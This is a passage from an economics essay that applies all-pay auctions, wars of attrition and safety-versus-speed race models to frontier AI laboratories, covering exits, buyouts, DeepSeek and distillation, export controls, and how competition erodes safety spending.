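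If its rival is equal in every other way but has signed no such contract, the rival leaves at the start about 94% of the time, given a prize of 100 for each and the same 1% chance that a company never quits. The contract has this effect only if the rival knows about it and has not already made a similar commitment. If both sign, neither gains an advantage, and each quits at a rate of 4% per year instead of 10% for as long as the contracts last, so they fight longer for the same prize.

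The commitment is much weaker when the laboratory can pass the capacity on. Leaving would again save 10 a year if it could rent out its unused machines at full price, and 7 if it could rent them out at half price. A laboratory that left in 2026 could have rented out its capacity at high prices, as SpaceX did, if its contracts allowed it. In a slump, the same contracts would make it much harder to leave.

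Some of the largest headline figures also include contracts that either side can end early. SpaceX's prospectus records Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to $45 billion in total. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* notes that either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic is therefore committed to about $3.75 billion at any time, one-twelfth of the total.

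The parties to a contract with no exit clause may still change it if both want to. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) gives the example of a company that borrows so that it will compete more aggressively. If the company and its lender have the same information, they may renegotiate the debt once it has served its purpose, so the debt won't deter rivals who foresee this. Renegotiation is less of a problem when one side knows something the other does not. A cloud company whose largest tenant was in trouble might also renegotiate, accepting a lower rent rather than leaving a data centre empty, particularly if it owned shares in the tenant.

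A contract is a liability only when the laboratory cannot afford it. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. Much of its revenue comes without a long-term commitment, but its payments to suppliers are fixed for years. Anthropic warns investors that missing some payments could put it in default on other agreements and make it lose access to computing capacity it needs. If that happened, the contracts would force Anthropic out of the race.

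### Whether the weakest left first

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI left early, within about three years of their founding and before the most expensive part of the race began. By the end of 2023, they had far less money behind them than OpenAI, to which Microsoft had promised about $13 billion, or Anthropic, to which Amazon and Google had together promised up to $6 billion.

But money does not explain which smaller laboratories left. Mistral, a French start-up, had raised about $0.5 billion by the end of 2023, a third of Inflection's total, and was still training models in 2026. Mistral may have had a larger prize to win, since some European governments and companies want a supplier outside the United States, or it may have had lower costs. Nobody can measure the prize or the costs well enough to have predicted in 2023 that Mistral would outlast Inflection. If a laboratory is called weak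 because it left, the theory cannot be refuted.

The prediction that the field falls at once to N + 1 has done worse. In the summer of 2026 ten laboratories were still training models on a large scale: OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX in the United States, four in China, and Mistral. That would fit a market with nine places, but nobody knows how many places there are. Andy Jassy's forecast of six to eight comparable frontier models would imply a field of seven to nine, which is close to ten. But he probably based his forecast partly on the number of existing laboratories, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the prediction.

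### What buyouts do to the contest

The simplest models also assume that a company that quits gets nothing. Suppose two companies each pay 10 a year to compete for 100, and the first to leave can sell itself to an outsider for 40. Winning is then worth 60 more than leaving, and each year of delay also costs the interest on the 40, say 2. Each company's annual exit rate therefore rises from 10/100 to 12/60, and the average time to the first exit falls from five years to two and a half.

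Buyouts may therefore help explain why the 2024 exits came so early. They reduce total spending less than this example suggests, because the buyers were also contestants. After their start-ups stopped bidding, Suleyman went on to run Microsoft's consumer AI business and Shazeer became one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, so they continued to compete with far more money behind them.

The prospect of selling a failed laboratory at a good price also attracts new contestants. Suppose an investor puts 100 into a new laboratory that has a 5% chance of returning 1,000. If failure means losing everything, the investment returns 50 on average, so it isn't worth making. If a larger company pays enough to return the investor's 100 in 60% of the failures, the average rises to 107. Start-up investors often have further protection from a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back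 from a sale before founders and staff receive anything.

New laboratories have continued to enter. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and raised $3 billion within a year without a product. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025. Two Chinese laboratories, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Meta had fallen well behind by 2025, but it spent heavily on researchers and released a competitive model in 2026.

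Klemperer and Bulow's model does not allow for such arrivals, because its contestants all start together and the prizes never change. But in the exit model of *Last-In First-Out Oligopoly Dynamics* (Abbring and Campbell, 2009), companies can enter as well as leave while demand varies. A company enters when demand is high enough to justify the cost, and survives until demand falls too far. Demand for AI has grown enormously since 2023, so such a model would lead us to expect new entrants.

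Abbring and Campbell assume that the newest company leaves first, because younger companies close more often in most industries. AI has not fit that pattern well so far. xAI was younger than all three start-ups that left in 2024, and Anthropic is about the same age as Character.AI. A fall in demand would test the assumption better, since all the exits so far happened while the market was growing and larger companies were eager to buy.

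## DeepSeek, distillation and export controls: when the winner cannot keep the prize

All-pay auctions and wars of attrition both assume that the winner keeps the prize. Outlasting every rival is worth little if a company that spent far less can offer nearly the same AI model a few months later. Chinese laboratories have been testing the assumption since January 2025, when the start-up DeepSeek gave away a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1.

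### What DeepSeek released and what it cost

DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024. R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, followed on 20 January 2025, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run or modify them. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition for American school students, against 79.2% for o1. It did worse than o1 on hard science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and on factual recall (30% against 47%), according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

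The famous cost figure of $5.6 million is for V3. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that this covers only the final training run, not earlier research and trial runs. Buying the 2,048 chips in the cluster DeepSeek used would cost about $61 million, assuming $30,000 each. Turning V3 into R1 took another $294,000 of chip time.

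A company's bid includes everything it spends for a chance of producing the model, even on failed experiments, so $5.6 million understates DeepSeek's bid. That figure is also not comparable with the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and training in 2024, because the $5 billion covered a whole year's work.

Nvidia's shares still fell 17% on 27 January, wiping out $593 billion of market value, a record one-day loss for any company, according to Gulf Today's *DeepSeek's AI model jolts global tech firms as Nvidia loses nearly $600b* (2025). Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, in *DeepSeek sparks global AI selloff, Nvidia losses about $593 billion of value*, attribute the sell-off to investors' fears that a cheap Chinese model threatened the dominance of the AI leaders.

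Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta went on to raise their combined capital spending from $246 billion in 2024 to $409 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that by June 2026 hyperscalers' capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, as Epoch AI had projected. This does not prove that executives thought the prize was as big as before, because they had ordered some of the 2025 equipment before R1 came out, and cheaper models can attract so much extra use that companies need more chips.

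### How long a lead lasts

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the closed models, whose owners keep the weights private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached Kimi's score of 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for models released at different times. That model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The leader in December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

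The gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew because no better open model came out for a month. R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI used its own capabilities index to estimate an average gap of four months since January 2026. In October it found a gap of six to seven months in hacking skills (*Open-weight models*). *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason for the difference is that developers train on material resembling the public questions. Closed laboratories also have better models that they have not released, but customers can choose only among models on sale, so the gap between released models matters more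 for profits.

Catching up also seems to take much less computing than leading. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index in January 2026, close to GPT-5's score of 150 less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that training K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computing as training GPT-5, though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative.

### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is one way to catch up cheaply. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek did this openly with R1, using 800,000 examples to improve six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

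The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI say that Chinese companies have also covertly distilled American models. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly broke the American laboratories' terms of use and hid behind resellers. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. They advise American laboratories to share information about suspicious users and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation.

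The published evidence is thin. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Epoch dates to August and September 2025, after that period ended and well after R1's release in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list doesn't help in judging how much distillation contributed to the original R1.

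China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them, the state newspaper Global Times reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry also defended distillation as a common practice, and had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Its response leaves open whether the six companies did what the agencies describe.

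Some leakage is deliberate, as when a lab publishes its model's weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) points out that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so K3 could spread much further than Moonshot's data centres allowed.

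### What leakage does to the prize

Suppose the best model would earn its owner an extra 100 if nobody could copy it, but the owner loses a fraction s of that to copying. The effect on spending depends on who gets that fraction.

If copying forces prices down, the share s of the prize that the winner loses goes to customers. With a prize of 100 and s at 30%, the winner keeps 70 and the loser gets nothing, so the firms are competing for 70. Two equal rivals in an all-pay auction then spend an average of 70 between them instead of 100, and each still expects zero profit.

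Suppose the total value V is 100 and the losing rival gets a share s of 30%. The winner then earns 70 and the loser 30, so winning is worth 40 more than losing, or V × (1 − 2s) in general. The two rivals spend 40 between them on average, and each expects to come out 30 ahead. At s = 50% they earn the same whoever wins, so neither has any reason to spend. The same would be true of laboratories that published everything.

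Lower spending is not always an improvement, because somebody has to train a model before anyone can copy it. If a competitive model costs at least 50 to train and winning is worth 40, nobody will train it, even if customers would gain far more than 50.

In an all-pay auction, even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, so if rivals narrow the winner's technical lead by copying, spending doesn't change unless the copying also cuts the winner's profit.

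### Spending again to renew the lead

Leakage may also make laboratories spend more often, though with a fixed release schedule it would reduce their total spending. Suppose the best model earns 10 a month more than its rivals, and equal laboratories compete to release a new one every six months. If each lead lasts until the next release, each prize is worth 60 and the laboratories together spend 240 over two years. If copies arrive after four months, each prize is worth 40 and two-year spending falls to 160.

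Now suppose the laboratories respond by releasing a new model every four months. There are then six contests in two years instead of four, each worth 40, so total spending returns to 240. Leakage has reduced spending on each contest but not the total. This no longer holds if a new model costs more to train than a short lead can earn, so the rising cost of each generation could eventually reduce total spending even though copying alone does not.

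Releases in 2026 fit this pattern. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is much too soon for a reaction, though, and Anthropic would have needed frequent releases anyway to keep up with OpenAI and Google. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, compares the pattern to a rubber band and expects its future to depend on whether the leading companies can stop others from replicating their models.

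### Export controls as a handicap

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A Chinese laboratory must use weaker chips, rent computing capacity abroad or pay a premium for smuggled hardware, so each unit of computing costs it more, which in the all-pay auction has the same effect as a smaller prize.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to an American leader and to its Chinese rival, and the leader pays 1 for each unit of computing.

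| Rival's cost per unit | Leader's average spending | Rival's average spending | Total spending | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 60% |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 75% |

Controls that raise the rival's cost from 1.25 to 2 cut total spending from 80 to 50, because the discouraged rival spends less and the leader can then spend less too. Half of the saving goes to the leader. If the leader's cost rose to 1.25 instead, while the rival's stayed at 1.25, the two would be equal again and total spending would rise to 100.

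This result needs a contest with one leader and one challenger. If two equally strong American laboratories are competing, they already spend 100 between them and the weaker Chinese laboratory should not bid, so raising its costs further changes nothing. It is more realistic to assume two strong American laboratories, but Chinese laboratories have kept bidding, perhaps because they have a protected market at home or because copying reduces what they need to spend.

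Measures against distillation could increase American spending. If they cut the share of a prize worth 100 that leaks to customers from 30% to 10%, two equal American laboratories would together spend 90 instead of 70.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese laboratories

Chinese models have stayed within a few months of the frontier under the export controls. In Raschka's figures, Moonshot's two releases in the second half of 2026 were closer to the frontier than R1 was, but Epoch found that the average gap between open and closed models widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Neither finding shows how far Chinese laboratories would have got with unrestricted access to chips. With more compute, they might have caught up entirely.

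Chinese AI firms showed clearer signs of strain in November 2026. The US Commerce Department introduced a new rule that month while American laboratories were cracking down on distillation, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Tencent said its next model would be late. Alibaba expected its cloud growth to slow over the coming year and return to its former pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*.

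Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases and expects that to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible gap of up to nine months. These are forecasts. Chip controls and the crackdown on distillation tightened together, so it will be hard to tell which caused any delay.

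A longer gap would make each lead more valuable. At 10 a month, a nine-month lead over Chinese copies would be worth 90 instead of 30, provided no other American laboratory caught up sooner. The handicap may also be temporary. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the restrictions give Beijing another reason to develop its own advanced chips faster, which would lower Chinese laboratories' costs again.

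### Customers who stay after the lead has gone

Kshirsagar and Chen argue that lasting profit comes from applications and customer relationships, because any technical lead is temporary. A business may spend months building a model into its software, then train its staff to use it and obtain security certificates for that supplier's system. By the time a rival's model is as good, switching may cost more than it saves. They compare this with internet search, where people could leave Google with one click but rarely did. Part of their case, written in October 2025, was that AI capabilities were levelling off. That has since proved wrong, but their point about switching costs does not depend on it.

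If they are right, even a short lead can justify heavy spending. A four-month lead that brings in 10 a month earns 40. But if the customers who sign up in those months stay for two more years and bring in 5 a month, the lead earns another 120, which a rival that copies the model does not get. Companies would then compete for the prize with low prices and sales staff as well as training runs.

Anthropic's revenue shows that a company can have very large sales with a lead of a few months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put its annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026. They also judged that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks behind that revenue, whereas nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. Contracts probably don't keep most of Anthropic's customers from leaving, since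 most of its revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use. They may stay because switching is inconvenient, or because the newest model is worth the extra money to them.

Many users have already switched models where switching is easy. Chen and Li report that Chinese models processed more text each week than American ones on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers change models easily, for 19 weeks in a row up to early September 2026. These figures measure the volume of text, and cheap models can process a lot of it for little money. OpenRouter's users are also unusually free to switch, compared with a bank that has spent a year getting one supplier's model approved.

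## Models in which laboratories give up safety to win

A laboratory can raise its bid without spending more money by shifting computing time, researchers and months of work from testing a model, or learning how to control it, to improving the next one. Its rivals can do the same, so the safety work that each laboratory gives up becomes part of its bid.

Suppose two laboratories each have 100 units of computing time and use 20 of them for safety. If the laboratory that puts more into capability wins, as in an all-pay auction, either one can win for certain by moving one unit from safety to capability. The other can respond by moving two, and this continues until neither does any safety work. Each still has an even chance of winning, but the winning model is more dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this a collective action problem, in which companies all invest less in safety than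 they would like and end up in much the same relative positions.

How much safety laboratories would give up depends on how much a disaster would hurt them and how much a little extra speed would help. Several models try to work this out for races in which each contestant chooses once. Races in which firms watch each other and can stop need a different kind of model.

### Capability minus caution

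*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

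Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, suggests that a company might prefer a rival's success to a disaster because coming first may bring only a modest advantage, or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy.

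Take first the case where teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the cut brings in ε × s × e/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The two are equal when

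s = μ/(e × n),

and if this gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each of the five wins only one time in five, so its own carelessness rarely hurts it, but cutting safety still improves its chance of winning by as much as it does with two teams.

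The maximum capability μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ = 1, a team that takes no precautions can make up for even the largest possible gap in capability. When μ = 2, it can make up for only half of that gap. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
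|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk of disaster, and adding teams usually raises it. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With the importance of capability at μ = 5 and enmity at e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

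Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them and starting joint projects. They also suggest steering research towards technical approaches in which a team gains little by being reckless.

A team that cuts safety and loses the race is not harmed by its own cuts, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Among the teams, the race is therefore closer to an ordinary auction, in which only the winner pays, than to an all-pay auction. A disaster would also harm people outside the race.

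### Knowing how strong the rival is

The most surprising result in the table is that the risk rises as the teams learn more. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and both know that one is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team would choose just under 0.3 and win, because a 30% chance of success is better than certain defeat. The leader can be sure of winning only with a safety level of 0.2 or lower, so it chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader were ahead by 0.8, the chance of disaster would be 20%.

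Public knowledge of capabilities therefore raises the risk of disaster when it shows that rivals are close and lowers it when it shows that they are far apart. Even in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the benefit can outweigh the harm. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% if everyone's capability is known and 56% if each team knows only its own.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, for two states developing a dangerous military technology, a state that leads by a given amount wins with probability

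1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. As m grows without limit, the smallest lead wins for certain, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

A less decisive race is usually safer, because cutting corners brings a less reliable reward. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, two states that know nothing about capability, with μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, face a 50% chance of disaster if even the smallest lead is decisive. As the race becomes less decisive, the chance falls to 35% when m is 6 and to zero when m is 2.

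Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that public knowledge of rivals' capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. When decisiveness is lower, two states that know they are far apart both become much more careful, and this outweighs the corner-cutting by states that know they are close. If each state knows only its own capability, neither learns that the race is effectively over. In a simulation in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager 2022), an early draft of the same work, public knowledge became riskier when m rose above about 6.

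During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the American government to allow time for more calculations. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute part of the project's hurry to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

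Where frontier AI falls on this scale depends on how laboratories make progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology improves on an existing one, and less so when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. If bigger training runs reliably produce better models, AI is towards the decisive end. Laboratories can also learn a good deal about their rivals' released models from public benchmarks, though they know less about unreleased ones. The best released models are often close together, and knowledge of rivals does most harm when a race is both decisive and close.

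In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, the effect of a wide gap between the states depends on how hostile they are. A moderately hostile state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. When hostility is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the paper.

The risk is also greater if the loser's AI can cause a disaster. In the earlier example, two teams know nothing about capability, μ = 1, enmity is 1 and the smallest lead decides the race. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, the chance of disaster in that example rises from 50% to 75%. Each team's precautions now provide only half the protection for its own prize, so it gives up less by being careless.

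### An all-pay contest with a tax and a second prize

None of this explains how many teams will compete. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018; journal version 2020) uses an all-pay contest to study that question. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

If one team invests x and its rival invests y, the first team wins with probability

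a × x/(b + x + y).

Here *a* is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and *b* measures how hard the research is. All the teams may fail, however much they invest.

Naudé and Dimitri assume that a team maximises its chance of winning, provided it does not expect to lose money. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a is 0.5, b is 10 and each unit of effort costs the first team 1. The team breaks even when total effort reaches 100 × 0.5/1 − 10 = 40. If it supplies all 40 units itself, it spends 40 for a 40% chance of winning, which is also worth 40.

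A rival with the same technology that pays 1.25 per unit breaks even at a total of 100 × 0.5/1.25 − 10 = 30. The first team has already taken the total past that point, so the rival would expect to lose money on any effort and stays out. With more teams, only the one with the highest break-even total takes part, or several if they tie for the highest.

This result depends heavily on the leading team's goal. If the leading team maximised its profit instead, it would invest about 12 units when alone, which is low enough for the rival to invest too. In equilibrium, the leading team then invests 8 units and the rival 22, so the rival is more likely to win (27.5% against 10%) despite being less efficient.

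Naudé and Dimitri concluded that there would never be very many serious competitors and put the number at around half a dozen. That was a fair guess, given that ten laboratories were still in the race in the summer of 2026. But their formula predicts a single entrant unless teams are exactly tied, so they based the guess more on their judgement of the industry.

Naudé and Dimitri also consider an intermediate prize for an AI that is advanced but not dominant. If this prize is worth 20 and the team's highest chance of winning it is 50%, the break-even total rises from 40 to 50, and the chance of reaching AGI rises from 40% to just under 42%. The intermediate prize therefore increases effort, which they say makes public control more urgent.

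Naudé and Dimitri nevertheless want governments to offer intermediate prizes through public procurement. A government that pays for an advanced AI can insist on safety features in the contract and require contractors to cooperate. They also expect a higher standard of research to leave fewer teams able to compete.

Their other main proposal is a tax that takes more of the prize the less friendly the winner's AGI is to human interests, and nothing if it is fully friendly. A tax of 50% would reduce the break-even total in the example from 40 to 15 and the chance of reaching AGI from 40% to 30%, while at 80% nobody would compete.

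In the model, such a tax discourages investment. But the teams choose only how much to invest and have no safety level to adjust, so the model does not show that the tax would make AI safer. The government would also have to measure friendliness, and to collect the tax after an AGI exists, which may be too late if the AGI is dangerous enough to cause a disaster.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

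In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety reduces the chance of what they call doom. They find that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

A much cruder example than theirs shows why. Suppose n firms have equal resources, and each firm's chance of being first equals its share of total spending on speed. If a firm is first, the chance of disaster equals the fraction of its resources that it spent on speed. Success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and every firm loses 100 in a disaster. In equilibrium, each firm spends a fraction (n − 1)/(3n − 1) of its resources on speed.

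| Firms | Resources spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | 29% | −14 |
| 10 | 31% | 31% | −24 |

A firm with many rivals is unlikely to win, so it will probably never face the consequences of its own haste. Extra speed still raises its chance of winning by lowering its rivals' chances.

With more than three firms, all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI, yet none gains by leaving. If one of five firms quits, the other four spend 27% of their resources on speed. The firm that left then expects to lose 27 from a possible disaster and has no chance of the prize, while by staying it expects to lose only 14. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical market size, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy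 school where two of the three researchers work, suggests that this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while building it as fast as they can.

#### Whether more resources help

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

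In the example, once the firms care about time, the effect of extra resources on safety depends on the number of firms. The effect is small here, but the reasons for it are general. Suppose the firms discount the future by 10% a year, and a firm that put everything into speed would need five years on average. With two firms, doubling everyone's resources reduces the chance of disaster from 23.2% to 22.4%. With three, the chance stays at 25%, and with five, it rises from 27.3% to 27.8%.

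When two firms compete, they expect to gain from AGI and want it soon. More resources bring it closer even if they don't rush, so they can take more care. With five firms, each expects AGI to hurt it and so has a reason to delay it by going slowly. More resources mean that AGI arrives soon whatever the firms do, so going slowly achieves less.

A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between two or three firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests combining policies that reduce the number of competitors with support for those that remain. Mergers would reduce the number of competitors, but they would also concentrate a powerful technology in fewer hands.

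#### Commitments and a public laboratory

A firm can also gain by committing to spend less on speed. In the two-firm example without discounting, suppose one firm commits to spending only 10% on speed. The other then does best by cutting its own share from 20% to about 15%, because its rival is slower. The chance of disaster falls from 20% to 13%. The firm that made the commitment wins less often, but its expected payoff rises slightly, from 20 to 22. Its rival's expected payoff rises much more, to 38, so each firm would prefer the other to make the commitment.

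The commitment works only if the rival believes it. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, makes the related point that firms may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds all of them reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can also help in some circumstances. In the example, the benefit depends on whether the public laboratory replaces a private firm or joins as an extra contestant. Suppose it has the same resources as a private firm and spends 10% of them on speed. If it replaces one of three private firms, the other two reduce the share they spend on speed from 25% to 22%, and the chance of disaster falls from 25% to just under 20%. If it joins two private firms, they raise their share from 20% to 22%, and the chance of disaster hardly changes.

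### Who pays for a disaster, and what safety costs

The models reach different conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about disasters and about the price of avoiding them.

| Model | What a team gives up for more safety | Whose AI can cause a disaster | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | An equal amount of its score | The winner's | All teams, though at e = 1 it is no worse than losing |
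| Emery-Xu and colleagues | An equal amount of its score, which lowers its odds | The winner's, and in one version also the loser's | Both states |
| Naudé and Dimitri | Teams do not choose a safety level | The winner's | Society, but not the teams |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources for speed | That of whichever firm is first | Every firm, including any that left |

The threat of a larger disaster makes a laboratory more careful only if its own care changes the odds. In the two-firm example, raising the loss from a disaster from 100 to 1,000 cuts the share of resources devoted to speed from 20% to about 4%. But if AGI carries the same 10% risk whoever builds it, a laboratory that holds back while its rival goes ahead avoids none of that risk, so the size of the disaster does not affect its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this conclusion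 about the timing of deployment.

Laboratories' beliefs therefore matter as much as the real risk. A laboratory that thinks its safety work is far better than its rivals' has a reason to be careful, but it also has a reason to win, because it expects a rival's AGI to be more dangerous than its own.

A laboratory may also be able to do more safety research without slowing its work on the next model. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a single laboratory that divides its computing capacity among customers, capability research and safety research. If the extra safety research uses capacity that would have served customers, it doesn't delay any new capabilities. Under Gan's main assumptions, this shift cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower.

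Gan models a laboratory that has a regulator but no rivals. In a race, a laboratory that took capacity away from customers would also lose revenue that it may need for later bids.

### If customers and regulators reward safety

Safety may also help a laboratory win. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, one commenter objected that teams need at least some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. A bank will not pay for a model that leaks its customers' data, and a regulator may refuse to let a company sell one.

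Armstrong and colleagues' model can include this with one extra term. Suppose the rewards for safety win back a fraction k of the score that a team gives up, so that its score is c − (1 − k) × s. When teams know nothing about capability, the safety level becomes

s = μ/((1 − k) × e × n),

again with a maximum of 1. For μ = 1 and e = 1, the chances of disaster are:

| Share of the cost of safety that rewards win back | 2 teams | 5 teams |
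|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 33% | 73% |
| 50% | 0% | 60% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% |

Modest rewards for safety reduce the risk, but adding teams still makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams stops increasing the danger only when the rewards cover most of the cost of safety, and the share they must cover rises with the number of teams. If safety brought in more than it cost, teams would not neglect it however many competitors they had, and there would be no reason to merge them.

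But customers can reward only the safety they notice. They notice when a model makes mistakes or loses their data, but they cannot easily tell whether it has a one in a thousand or a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. Market rewards could even shift effort from preventing rare disasters to preventing everyday faults. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes a similar objection to relying on markets, noting that healthy competition did not stop the spread of addictive content and the recommendation algorithms that promote it.

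Regulators can demand precautions that customers would never notice. Suppose a rule requires both teams in the two-team example to choose a safety level of at least 0.8, when they would otherwise choose 0.5. The rule slows them equally, so each still wins half the time, but the prize is more likely to survive. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.40, so both should welcome the rule.

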